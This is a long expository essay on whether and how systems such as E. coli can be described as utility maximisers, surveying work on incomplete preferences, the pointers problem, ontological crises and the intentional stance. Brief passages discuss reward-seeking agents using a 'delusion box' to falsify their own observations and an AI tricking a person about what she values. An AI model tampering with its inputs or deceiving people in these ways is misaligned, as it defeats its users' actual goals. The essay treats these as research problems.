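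Thornley reviewed the results that people cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from four axioms and does not involve dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments show that certain agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it links avoiding dominated policies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

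Given any two options, an agent with complete preferences either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley points out that an agent might do neither, and he calls this a preferential gap. He distinguishes it from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar, but someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

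A gap means that no single sum of money measures the difference between two outcomes. Suppose the owner of the egg would swap it for the album only if she also received at least $1,000, and would want at least as much to swap the album for the egg if she owned the album instead. An observer who uses money as a measuring stick will find a range of $2,000 in which neither outcome ranks higher. A utility function would have to give each outcome one number, leaving a single difference for money to make up. For some gaps, no payment may be large enough to make her swap.

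A short theorem from the replies to Thornley shows where completeness is assumed. Let $a(w,w')$ be the amount an agent would pay to move from world $w$ to world $w'$, negative if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose no sequence of moves that returns to its starting point has a positive total. Then if the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to go from 3 back to 1, since otherwise the three moves would have a positive total. The theorem is about avoiding loss, but it assumes that the agent has a price for every pair of worlds, and an agent with a gap in its preferences has no price for some pairs.

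Gaps in an agent's preferences can seem to leave it open to bad trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse option A−, and cannot rank B against either. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with A− when it could have kept A. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down, so after giving up A it would refuse A−. He shows that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades will come up, and it can take its later choices into account when making earlier ones.

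The rule works well for a planner with a good memory but less well for a bacterium. *E. coli*'s methyl groups record concentrations from only the last few seconds. A cell that takes a minute to move from patch A to patch B has no record of A by the time it arrives, so it cannot reject a third patch for being worse than A. Thornley's reply therefore supports the possibility of a sophisticated agent with gaps more than that of a simple one.

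### Committees and markets

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth had already described systems that have no utility function and yet waste nothing. One example is a committee of two people choosing a pizza, where every change needs both members to agree. One member cares only whether there is pepperoni, and the other cares only whether there are mushrooms. They will move from plain cheese to either topping, and from either topping to both. But the first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushrooms, and the second vetoes the reverse, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. Nobody can bring the committee back to where it started at a loss through a series of swaps, because at some point one of the members would be worse off and would refuse.

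Wentworth argued that we can describe any preferences over finitely many options as those of a committee of utility maximisers with vetoes, as long as the preferences aren't circular. Some preferences need a larger committee than others, and an ordinary utility maximiser is a committee of one.

A market is similar, because traders turn down deals that make them worse off. In the earlier example with Apple and Google shares, the exchange rate depended on which trader was richer. We could try to give this market a utility function by counting each distribution of wealth as a separate outcome, as Maurice counted two ways of staying at home. This removes the dependence on history, but it adds pairs of outcomes with no price. The market has no preference between the outcomes in these pairs, since the traders will never agree simply to hand wealth from one to another.

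Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, disputed how far this goes. His *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) reconstructs a real conversation, and Wentworth said that it did not misrepresent him in any important way. The dialogue distinguishes avoiding losses from taking guaranteed gains. Suppose you refuse to give up a mushroom for a pepper. Then you should be willing to give up a pepper for two mushrooms, because accepting both trades would leave you with one more mushroom than refusing both. A system with gaps in its preferences may refuse both and miss the extra mushroom, even though nobody can extract anything from it.

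Soares first objected that a market should have preferences over who owns what, not over total holdings. Wentworth answered with two offers to a market made up of Alice and Bob. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms; in the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. The market turns down both, because each offer makes one of them worse off. If it accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and Bob would have lost nothing. Soares replied that sensible traders would accept both, and Alice would then give Bob one of her peppers, so that each ended up with one more. Even traders who could not make side payments might do better by cooperating. If a coin toss decides which of them gains $1,000,000 while the other loses $1, and both agree beforehand to accept the result, each gains $499,999.50 on average.

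In the dialogue, this partly changed Wentworth's mind, but he pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start trading ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, with each other. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding losses. His claim was about intelligent agents that value resources and can find ways to cooperate. The parts of a bacterium cannot negotiate, so his argument gives no reason to expect a bacterium to have complete preferences.

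### Contracts that fill the gaps

Wentworth had changed his view by the time of *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with Lorell. They argue that a committee with gaps can usually do better by agreeing to a contract that fills them. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and have the following utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
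| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. We cannot treat this lack of an agreed preference as indifference, because anchovy would then rank equally with both mushroom and pepperoni, and pepperoni could not rank above mushroom.

Some invented numbers show how a contract helps. Over 60 evenings, suppose they start with mushroom on 40 and can swap it for anchovy, and start with anchovy on the other 20 and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap to anchovy and David vetoes every swap to pepperoni. If David agrees to give up his veto completely and John gives up his with probability one half, the expected results are:

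| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 20 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 40 | 20 | 160 | 100 |
| David gives up his, John has a half chance of giving up his | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 120 |

If both give up their vetoes outright, John gains nothing, so he has no reason to sign. With the half chance, they expect anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom on 20 evenings, which both prefer.

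The general claim is that a similar contract exists whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. When no three options are related like this, having no preference works like indifference, and a utility function exists. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this kind are unstable. They also list weaknesses in the argument. It assumes that the members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they have the same beliefs about which offers will come up. One commenter added that contracts may not be worth arranging.

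In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed the loss on the veto rule rather than on the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that knows an offer of pepperoni is coming can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, without deciding how anchovy ranks. If it doesn't know the offer is coming, it won't notice what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The argument then works only if something else shapes the agent beforehand, such as a designer, a training process or evolution.

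Even a designer may gain nothing by filling a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B, which it cannot rank. Half the time, choosing B would later let it swap B for something better than A, and half the time, choosing A would later let it swap A for something better than B. If the agent picks A with probability $p$, it misses an improvement on its choice with probability $\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$, whatever $p$ is. A designer who fixes the choice in advance can do better only if one opportunity is more common than the other. Similarly, natural selection might close a bacterium's gap between two foods if choosing one of them first is regularly better for the cells in their surroundings, but we cannot assume that it closes every gap.

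### What is left without completeness

If preferences need not be complete, we no longer have a general argument that anything which avoids waste must maximise a single utility function. Anyone making the argument that Bales describes would need a separate reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences. We can still test for circular strict preferences, which Thornley accepts expose an agent to loss. A system that passes this test may have a single utility function or may behave like a committee.

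We can test whether a single utility function over wells and energy fits a cell's choices by measuring how much extra energy gets it to switch wells in each direction. Suppose wells A and B contain different nutrients, and an experimenter adds energy to one well until a cell in the other moves across, after allowing for the energy used in crossing. If a cell in A moves to B only for at least one extra unit, such a function predicts that a cell in B with the same reserves would give up as much as one unit to move to A. If the cell instead needs four extra units to move in either direction, no single amount of energy makes up for the difference between A and B, and no such function fits.

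## The view that utility is defined over variables in the system's own model

An experimenter who measures how much extra energy gets a cell to switch wells assumes that the cell's utility function takes wells and energy as inputs. The experimenter chose those categories, and the cell may contain nothing that corresponds to them. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* instead takes the inputs from the system's own world model. It is mainly about an AI trying to help a person, but its set-up applies to anything that uses a model to choose.

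### An agent that cannot see what it values

Wentworth starts with an idealised agent that stands in for a human. Its world model is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its causes. If $X$ stands for all the variables in the diagram, the agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$E[\,u(X)\mid do(A=a)\,],$$

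where $do(A=a)$ means that the agent sets the action itself, as opposed to learning that it occurred.

This is ordinary expected utility, except that the inputs to $u$ are variables in the agent's own diagram. The agent never observes most of these variables. For example, a person infers that there are trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches her eyes. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

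Suppose a bacterium had a model like this, with one latent variable: whether the cell is heading up or down the sugar gradient. Running takes it into richer water, which has utility 1, only if it is heading up. Both directions are equally likely beforehand, and the receptors register a rise 70% of the time when the cell is heading up and 30% of the time when it is heading down. After a rise, Bayes' theorem gives

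$$P(\text{up}\mid\text{rise})=\frac{0.7\times0.5}{0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=0.7.$$

Running therefore has expected utility 0.7. If tumbling gives 0.5, as in the earlier example, the cell runs. But three in ten of the cells that sense a rise are heading down. They run too, because they have the same estimate as the others, and they get utility 0. The cell's choice depends on its estimate of the latent variable, while its utility depends on the variable's true value.

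### Valuing things without computing them

A world model has to fit inside the world it describes, so an agent can't store a separate entry for everything. Programmers solve a similar problem when they represent an infinite list, such as all the even numbers, in finite memory. They use lazy evaluation, in which the program stores a rule for producing entries and computes an entry only when it is needed. Wentworth suggests that people's world models work the same way, and that we expand a part of the model only when we need it to answer a question.

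We can be lazy about utility as well, because choosing between two actions requires only the difference between them. Suppose utility is a sum of separate terms, $u(X)=\sum_i f_i(X_i)$, and a choice between actions $a$ and $b$ affects only $X_3$. Writing $E_a$ for the expectation when the agent does $a$, we have

$$E_a[u(X)]-E_b[u(X)]=E_a[f_3(X_3)]-E_b[f_3(X_3)].$$

All the other terms cancel, however many there are. Wentworth, for example, values the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but hardly any of his actions affect it in a way he could predict, so he never has to estimate it. A utility function can even depend on people the agent has never thought about.

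The cancellation relies on the terms being separate. Someone who wants everyone to be equally happy can't decide whether to cheer up a neighbour without some idea of how happy other people are. She can still leave most of her model unexpanded, but she has to consider more of it than Wentworth does.

An agent may also never learn how well things turned out. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, we don't get what we wanted, and we may never find out.

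### Pictures, strangers and ghosts

Wentworth's essay opens with an example in which an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention. If the pictures don't show the genocide, she will rank this world about as high as a similar world without it. If a few pictures show mass graves, they will probably come from news reports, and the AI may conclude that she dislikes genocides that make the news. The AI has learned what affects her estimate of a world, but she cares whether people are being killed.

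Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead would help only if she could predict their consequences. Some actions may not fit into her model, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into the model of someone several centuries ago.

An observer cannot always tell what an agent cares about from its behaviour, even if the agent reasons perfectly. Let $Z$ be the happiness of strangers whom none of the agent's actions can affect. For any function $g$ with a finite expected value, the utility functions $u(X)$ and $u(X)+g(Z)$ lead to the same choices, because $g(Z)$ adds the same amount to the expected utility of every action. The agent could therefore wish the strangers well, wish them harm or not care about them, and it would behave the same way. We could distinguish these cases if we knew what the agent would do if it could affect the strangers, but by assumption it never can.

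If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy her. An AI could trick her into believing that the ghosts are happy, but this isn't what she wants.

One reader replied that most of a person's values don't involve ghosts, so she can conclude that there are none and go on protecting her family. In 2021 Abram Demski gave a harder version, in which all her reasons for being honest and for not murdering her relatives depend on keeping her ancestors' ghosts happy. She may not trust in advance how she would react to learning that there are no ghosts, so even an accurate prediction of how she would change might not tell us what she values in a world without them.

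### The correspondence between models

Part of the pointers problem is to say what it means for a latent variable to correspond to something outside its model. One latent variable may match a function of many other variables. In a gas, for example, temperature corresponds to the average kinetic energy of a huge number of molecules.

Wentworth thinks the conceptual difficulty comes from the pointers, not the values. He compares it to the problem facing an AI that has to learn to imitate grep, a program that searches text, but has no access to text and no way to take it as input. The AI can't learn a function without something to use as the function's inputs. Similarly, we couldn't learn a cell's ranking of outcomes without knowing what its outcomes are.

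Some latent variables clearly correspond to something in the world. Trees occur in many places, and examining one tells us about others, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. At the other extreme, someone can have a clear idea of a perpetual motion machine even though one probably can't exist.

Demski's example of depression lies in between. Many psychologists think depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms. A model with one latent variable may still predict a patient's symptoms well. Demski therefore distinguishes between using a latent variable for convenience and believing that it exists. The distinction matters little for prediction, but it matters to someone who wants depression to go away and has a helper whose more accurate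 model contains no such variable.

He suggests that the helper ask what the person herself would accept as a better estimate, rather than just look for the best translation between the two models, because there may be no good translation. She might trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed someone is, even if the psychiatrist's theory is very different from hers. This relies on her having opinions about what makes an estimate reliable. A bacterium has no such opinions, so the suggestion is more useful to a person's assistant than to a biologist studying bacteria.

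Another reader of Wentworth's essay argued that an advanced AI would understand English well enough to know what people's concepts refer to. Wentworth replied that knowing what someone means is different from being motivated to do it. A third participant doubted that the AI would know what people mean, since two speakers can attach different concepts to the same word, as physicists in different periods have done with "gravity". The argument from understanding English also doesn't apply to systems that don't use language.

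### Caring about states and caring about estimates

For Demski, the new part of Wentworth's account was a conflict between two facts. The things we care about are variables in our models, but we care about their actual values rather than our estimates of them. A system that cares about its estimates can behave just like one that cares about the world, as long as it cannot interfere with its own senses.

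Suppose one cell's utility is the amount of sugar around it and another's is its estimate of that amount. Both swim towards a grain of sugar. Now suppose each can release a molecule that binds to its own receptors and imitates sugar. The second cell will release the molecule and stay where it is. The first will keep swimming if its model includes the effects of the release, because the imitation adds no sugar. An observer can therefore distinguish the two cells by giving them a way to change what they sense without changing the amount of sugar.

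Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) used this difference to design agents that would not deceive themselves. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had described a delusion box, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations, and argued that agents seeking a reward signal would choose to use it. Hibbard gave his own dogs as an example. He could not see or hear them, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged from his mental model that they were happy. Because he cared about them, he had a reason to keep the model accurate.

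His agents work in two steps. They first infer a model $q$ of the environment from their history $h$ of actions and observations, and they then compute utility from the model's hidden states. Since they don't know which sequence of hidden states $z$ occurred, they take an average:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

In one of his examples, the environment has three true-or-false variables that change in a nearly regular pattern. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. The third variable always equals the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. The agent can also replace its observations with values it chooses. If it does this once, it has to predict the visible variable it can no longer see, and the pattern fails 1% of the time. Its expected utility at the next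 step is then 0.99, and this falls towards 0.5 if it keeps replacing its observations, so the agent chooses not to replace them.

The incentive to keep watching comes from the agent's uncertainty. Hibbard points out that if the environment were perfectly predictable, an agent that had learned the pattern would gain nothing from further observation. He argues from examples and does not claim a proof for a broad class of agents.

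Hibbard's formula shows that any utility function over hidden states also gives us a utility function over histories. The history includes the agent's own actions, so the function can ignore a rise in sugar readings that the agent caused by tampering, which a function of observations alone couldn't do. But the function of histories alone doesn't explain its scores. Many different histories may have similar scores because they are all good evidence of sugar, and we can see this only if sugar is a variable in the model.

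### When the model changes

An agent that learns may replace the variables its utility function is defined over. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states or objects in an agent's model. His example is an agent that tries to keep part of a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means.

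De Blanc proposes mapping each state of the new model to states of the old one. If $U$ is the old utility function and $\phi$ is the map, then $U\circ\phi$ gives each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. The map can also give probabilities over several old states, in which case the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

To choose the map, he compares the predictions of the two models. Translating a state from the new model to the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting with the new model directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will observe. His program searches for the pair of maps that minimises the total mismatch.

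He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end, and its first model of the corridor has four cells. It then discovers that there are five. The third column of the table below shows the utilities given by the best map from ten runs of the program. The last column shows what the same map gives for a different goal, standing in the second cell of the old model.

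| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Goal: right end | Goal: second old cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as expected. The second goal is preserved less well, because the new middle cell has no exact counterpart and gets half the value. Nothing about the corridor makes half the correct value. Someone who wanted to be one step from the left end would give the middle cell 0, while someone who wanted to be in the left half of the corridor might give it a different value.

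De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also returns a map even when the old and new models don't correspond well. If the old model had states only for happy and unhappy ghosts, each state of a ghostless model would still map to some mixture of the two and get its utility from that mixture. The agent could treat a large remaining mismatch as a warning. When Demski questioned whether there was a general way of matching models, Wentworth replied that there probably was, as long as the method could report an error in cases like ghosts.

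Hibbard avoids translating an old utility function by writing the original as a specification, which the agent matches to its model once it has learned one. A designer might assign a utility of 1 whenever John Smith is healthy, and the agent would have to find something in its model that fits the description of John Smith and his health. If it finds nothing, it fails or keeps looking. The match may also change as the agent keeps learning, so the later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes utility at every step depend on the entire history, as the model does. This approach requires a designer who knows enough about the environment to write the specification. Nobody wrote one for *E. coli*, so a biologist would have to infer the specification as well as the model.

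### A fixed model for an agent that learns

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that Wentworth's account leaves out learning. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, she argues that people either have no single fixed world model or have one that we should think of as a prior, an initial assignment of probabilities to many hypotheses about the world. A person's utility function then has to make sense under every hypothesis, including those the person currently thinks unlikely.

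Kosoy's solution has two levels. The first is a fixed ontological model, which has a set of states $S_{\text{ont}}$ and assigns each a reward $r$. By design, this model gives a range of probabilities for what happens next, where an ordinary model would give a single probability. The second level consists of the hypotheses the agent learns about. Each hypothesis has its own set of states $S$, usually more detailed, and an interpretation map $\iota:S\to S_{\text{ont}}$. The reward for a state $s$ in $S$ is $r(\iota(s))$.

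If a bacterium could learn, its fixed model might have just two states, "at food" with reward 1 and "away from food" with reward 0. Its hypotheses might include the following.

| Hypothesis about the dish | Detailed state | Interpretation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grain of sugar | beside the grain | at food | 1 |
| One grain of sugar | 5 mm from the grain | away from food | 0 |
| Two grains of sugar | beside the second grain | at food | 1 |
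| One grain of something indigestible | beside the grain | away from food | 0 |

The interpretation must be consistent with what can happen under the fixed model. A cell just outside the food is more likely to reach it in the next second than one 5 mm away, although both count as "away from food". No single probability of reaching the food would be right for both cells, but a range can include the right probability for each.

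De Blanc's agent also gets its new utilities by mapping detailed states to older ones, but it has to find the map after its model changes. In Kosoy's construction, each hypothesis comes with its map from the start, so the agent can change its mind about the dish without working out what it values. It can pursue rewards that depend on latent variables without starting with the correct model of the world.

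The drawback is that the agent can never revise the fixed model and can consider only hypotheses that fit it. Kosoy accepts this, and relies on the model being loose enough to fit many possible worlds. In the ghost example, the fixed model would need to include a state with no ghosts and a reward for that state. Whoever wrote the model would already have to know what a believer in ghosts should value if there are none, and Demski's believer could not say.

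Another difficulty is that rewards can depend on states the agent doesn't observe, which Kosoy calls imperceptible rewards. Suppose the cell can sense only what binds to its receptors, and a sugar grain and an indigestible one produce the same observations. Swimming to a grain lowers utility by 0.2. If the cell's prior gives sugar a probability of 0.9, swimming there has an expected value of $0.9-0.2=0.7$, so it goes. If the prior gives sugar a probability of 0.1, the expected value is $-0.1$, so it stays away. However many grains the cell visits, its observations won't change the probability it assigns to sugar. Kosoy leaves open what we can guarantee about learning in such cases. An observer has a similar problem, because a cell that stays away might value food but doubt that the grain is sugar, or it might not value food.

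Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI acting for someone should use her prior as well as her utility function. Otherwise it might make plans based on beliefs she has no reason to trust. Kosoy argues that the AI could still do better than she does because it can have different ways of observing and acting, including access to a computer that lets it consider more hypotheses.

### Whether a bacterium has a latent variable

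If *E. coli* has a world model, the latent variable in it would be something like the past concentration of sugar or the direction of the gradient. The methylation of the cell's receptors, which acts as its memory of recent concentrations, is the best candidate for something like a latent variable inside the cell, but it would be part of the cell's estimate of the concentration or gradient, much as a person's brain state is part of her estimate of whether a friend is happy. On Wentworth's account, the utility function takes the friend's happiness as its input, not the brain state.

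Methylation does some of what an estimate should do, since it helps the cell get closer to sugar. But we can explain everything the cell does by its chemistry, without treating sugar as food. The mercury in a thermometer also tracks something outside itself, and few people would say a thermometer has a world model. The methylation level is also a single number that follows recent concentrations, which is much simpler than the causal diagram Wentworth gave his ideal agent.

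Even if we accept that methylation is an estimate, we have to decide what it estimates. The indigestible substance in the earlier example would change the methylation just as sugar does, and the cell would swim towards it whichever latent variable we chose. Swimming towards it is a mistake if the latent variable is sugar, but correct if the variable is the concentration of whatever binds to the receptor.

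We could test whether other evidence can override the signal from the receptors. If a cell that had absorbed nothing for an hour stopped responding to the indigestible substance but still responded to other attractants, we would have some reason to say that it had been treating binding as evidence of food. If no amount of starvation changed its response, we would have little reason to say that its model includes food at all. We could also look for the model directly in the cell's internal states, but we would need to know what would count as finding one.

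The essay *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) offers a criterion that could apply here. Under this criterion, a concept binds to reality when it maps reliably onto things in the world, the agent gains real predictive power from it, and the agent has generalised, so that its concept of a tree works for trees it hasn't seen before. The essay criticises Wentworth and Lorell for working mostly with examples such as dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and proposes a wider set that includes balls in general, one particular ball, monogamy and consciousness.

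One of the essay's readers suggested chairs as a further example. Rocking chairs and bar stools look very different, but one person can sit on either. Similarly, "food" for a bacterium groups together molecules that the cell can use, and an organism with different enzymes would group them differently. This gives us less reason to expect every good model of the dish to contain the same variable. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell allow that two models of the same observations may use completely different latent variables, and look for conditions under which we can still translate between them.

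### Whose model, again

In a January 2025 essay on what it means to align an AI, Wentworth returned to the inputs of goals and argued that a goal makes sense only if certain patterns exist in the world. For example, a farmer may want his new hen to be third in the pecking order, but if the hens peck each other in circles, no such order exists. The farmer can then try to get the hens to form an order, or he can ask why he wanted this and pursue that aim another way. The second option is also open to the ghost believer if she had a further reason for wanting the ghosts to be happy.

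In the same essay he counts *E. coli* and thermostats as basic agents, because they act differently in different conditions and so bring about similar results. His test is whether we can describe such a system compactly by treating it as choosing its outputs to achieve a consistent goal. He says the pointers problem is particularly relevant here, and that what kind of input a goal takes is still a central open question.

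In 2020 he took the inputs to the utility function to be latent variables in the agent's own world model. His tentative answer in 2025 is that they are typically latent variables in the program that gives the compact description, and he does not assume that a basic agent contains a world model. Sugar could therefore be an input to a bacterium's utility function even if nothing in the cell represents sugar, as long as the shortest good description of how the cell swims has a variable for it.

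## The view that a utility maximiser is whatever is best predicted as one

A short description of a system is useful because it lets an observer predict what the system will do without tracking all its parts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this usefulness the test of whether something has beliefs and desires. By the same test, a bacterium is a utility maximiser to the extent that treating it as one lets an observer predict how it swims, whatever chemistry produces the swimming.

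### The intentional stance

Dennett set out this way of predicting things, which he calls the intentional stance, in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An observer works out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that the system will do it. The alternative is to apply the laws of physics to the system's parts. If someone throws a brick at a man, we can easily predict that he will duck, but we could not predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

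In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to explain when a description like this captures something real. He printed frames of 900 black or white dots, all based on the same pattern of five black squares, and added different amounts of noise. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are out of place, we can send the rule for the squares and the positions of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each. With a quarter of the dots flipped at random, an efficient code still needs only about 730 bits plus the rule. With half of them flipped, the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

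His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to one simple rule. A computer built out of these squares could play chess. Someone could use the rule to predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knows that the computer plays chess could instead look for a good move, which takes far less work but will sometimes give the wrong prediction because the program may play badly.

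This makes the label depend on what observers can do. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed the point by imagining an alien who can compute every physical cause and effect, and so would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to anything in order to predict it. As *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts, Dennett replied that the alien would still miss something real. It could predict every square of a chess program running in the Game of Life without noticing that a quite different machine running the same program would make the same moves.

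Dennett accepts that the same behaviour may contain more than one real pattern. Two people might bet on what a friend will do next, using different accounts of what she believes and wants. Each makes some mistakes and they sometimes disagree, but both still win money over the years. He thinks there need not be any further fact about which account gives her real beliefs. Likewise, two utility functions might predict a bacterium's behaviour equally well overall but disagree about some of its runs. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that AI researchers should ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, and stop debating whether it is one.

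### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which plans how to reach a goal. An agent in this scheme usually takes a best action but sometimes makes a mistake, at a rate the observer does not know.

The observer starts with many possible devices and many possible goals, each with a prior weight. Let $x$ be the system's observations and $y$ its actions. Averaging over the devices gives a probability $M_d(y\mid x)$ for the actions, and averaging over the goals and error rates gives another, $M_g(y\mid x)$. If the observer thinks beforehand that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

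$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}.$$

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to what was in the square ahead and to the last move. The agents had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives each description's surprise, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the moves. Lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means that one description gave the moves about ten times the probability that the other did.

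| What the triangle did | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Made 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (probability 0.92) |

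The long route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's behaviour because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there.

These verdicts depend on which descriptions the observer allowed in advance. In the fourth row, the agents could change goals. If each agent has to keep one goal throughout, the agent description's surprise rises to 92.1 and the device description predicts better. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classed as a device, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so no agent description could have predicted it well. The random triangle is a device only by default, since an observer who gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would have a surprise of $100\ln 4\approx138.6$, which is lower than under either description.

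### Why a list of the behaviour is no use

Suppose a biologist notes once a second for an hour whether a simplified cell is running or tumbling, and also knows what its receptors are sensing. Listing the cell's choices takes 3,600 bits. The history-matching utility function has to contain this list, so using it doesn't shorten the description. But suppose the cell runs when the concentration is rising and tumbles when it is falling, and gets one choice in ten wrong. Describing it as a cell that seeks higher concentrations and errs a tenth of the time reduces the 3,600 bits to about 1,690, plus a few bits to state the goal.

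Dennett considers a similar trick, which is to name one of his frames "F" and transmit it with a single letter. But a system that can name every possible frame needs $2^{900}$ names, and most of those names will be about as long as the list of dots.

A trivial utility function need not be long. If a short program produces the behaviour, the function can give 1 for doing whatever that program does, which makes it only slightly longer than the program. But it is never the shortest description, because the program alone is shorter and makes the same predictions. If each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, as in one of the priors that Orseau and colleagues consider, a function 20 bits longer than the program starts out about a million times less likely, and observing more behaviour cannot change that ratio.

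The same reasoning limits the advantage of describing a system as an agent, even when it really has a goal. A device can include a planner and its goal, so if the planner takes 1,000 bits to write, describing the system as an agent can save at most roughly 1,000 bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this limit by also penalising devices for computing time. But they don't penalise agents for planning, so a heavy penalty on devices could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of each goal. The system's behaviour doesn't determine the right penalty, which is partly why they call the resulting probability subjective.

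### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by assuming it chooses at random.

A utility function alone doesn't say how often a system will make mistakes. For every average utility that the system could achieve, they therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little else as possible. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

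$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}},$$

where $s$ is what the system observes, $d$ is an option and $\beta$ is a number that measures competence. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes almost certain. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses whichever of these policies predicts the real policy $\pi$ best:

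$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^*}\;E_\pi\!\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi^*(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\text{Pa}_D$ stands for the variables that a decision responds to, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

In the worked example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility function is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has $\beta=\ln 2$, which gives the mouse an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. The average log probability of this prediction is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$, compared with $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.69$ for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

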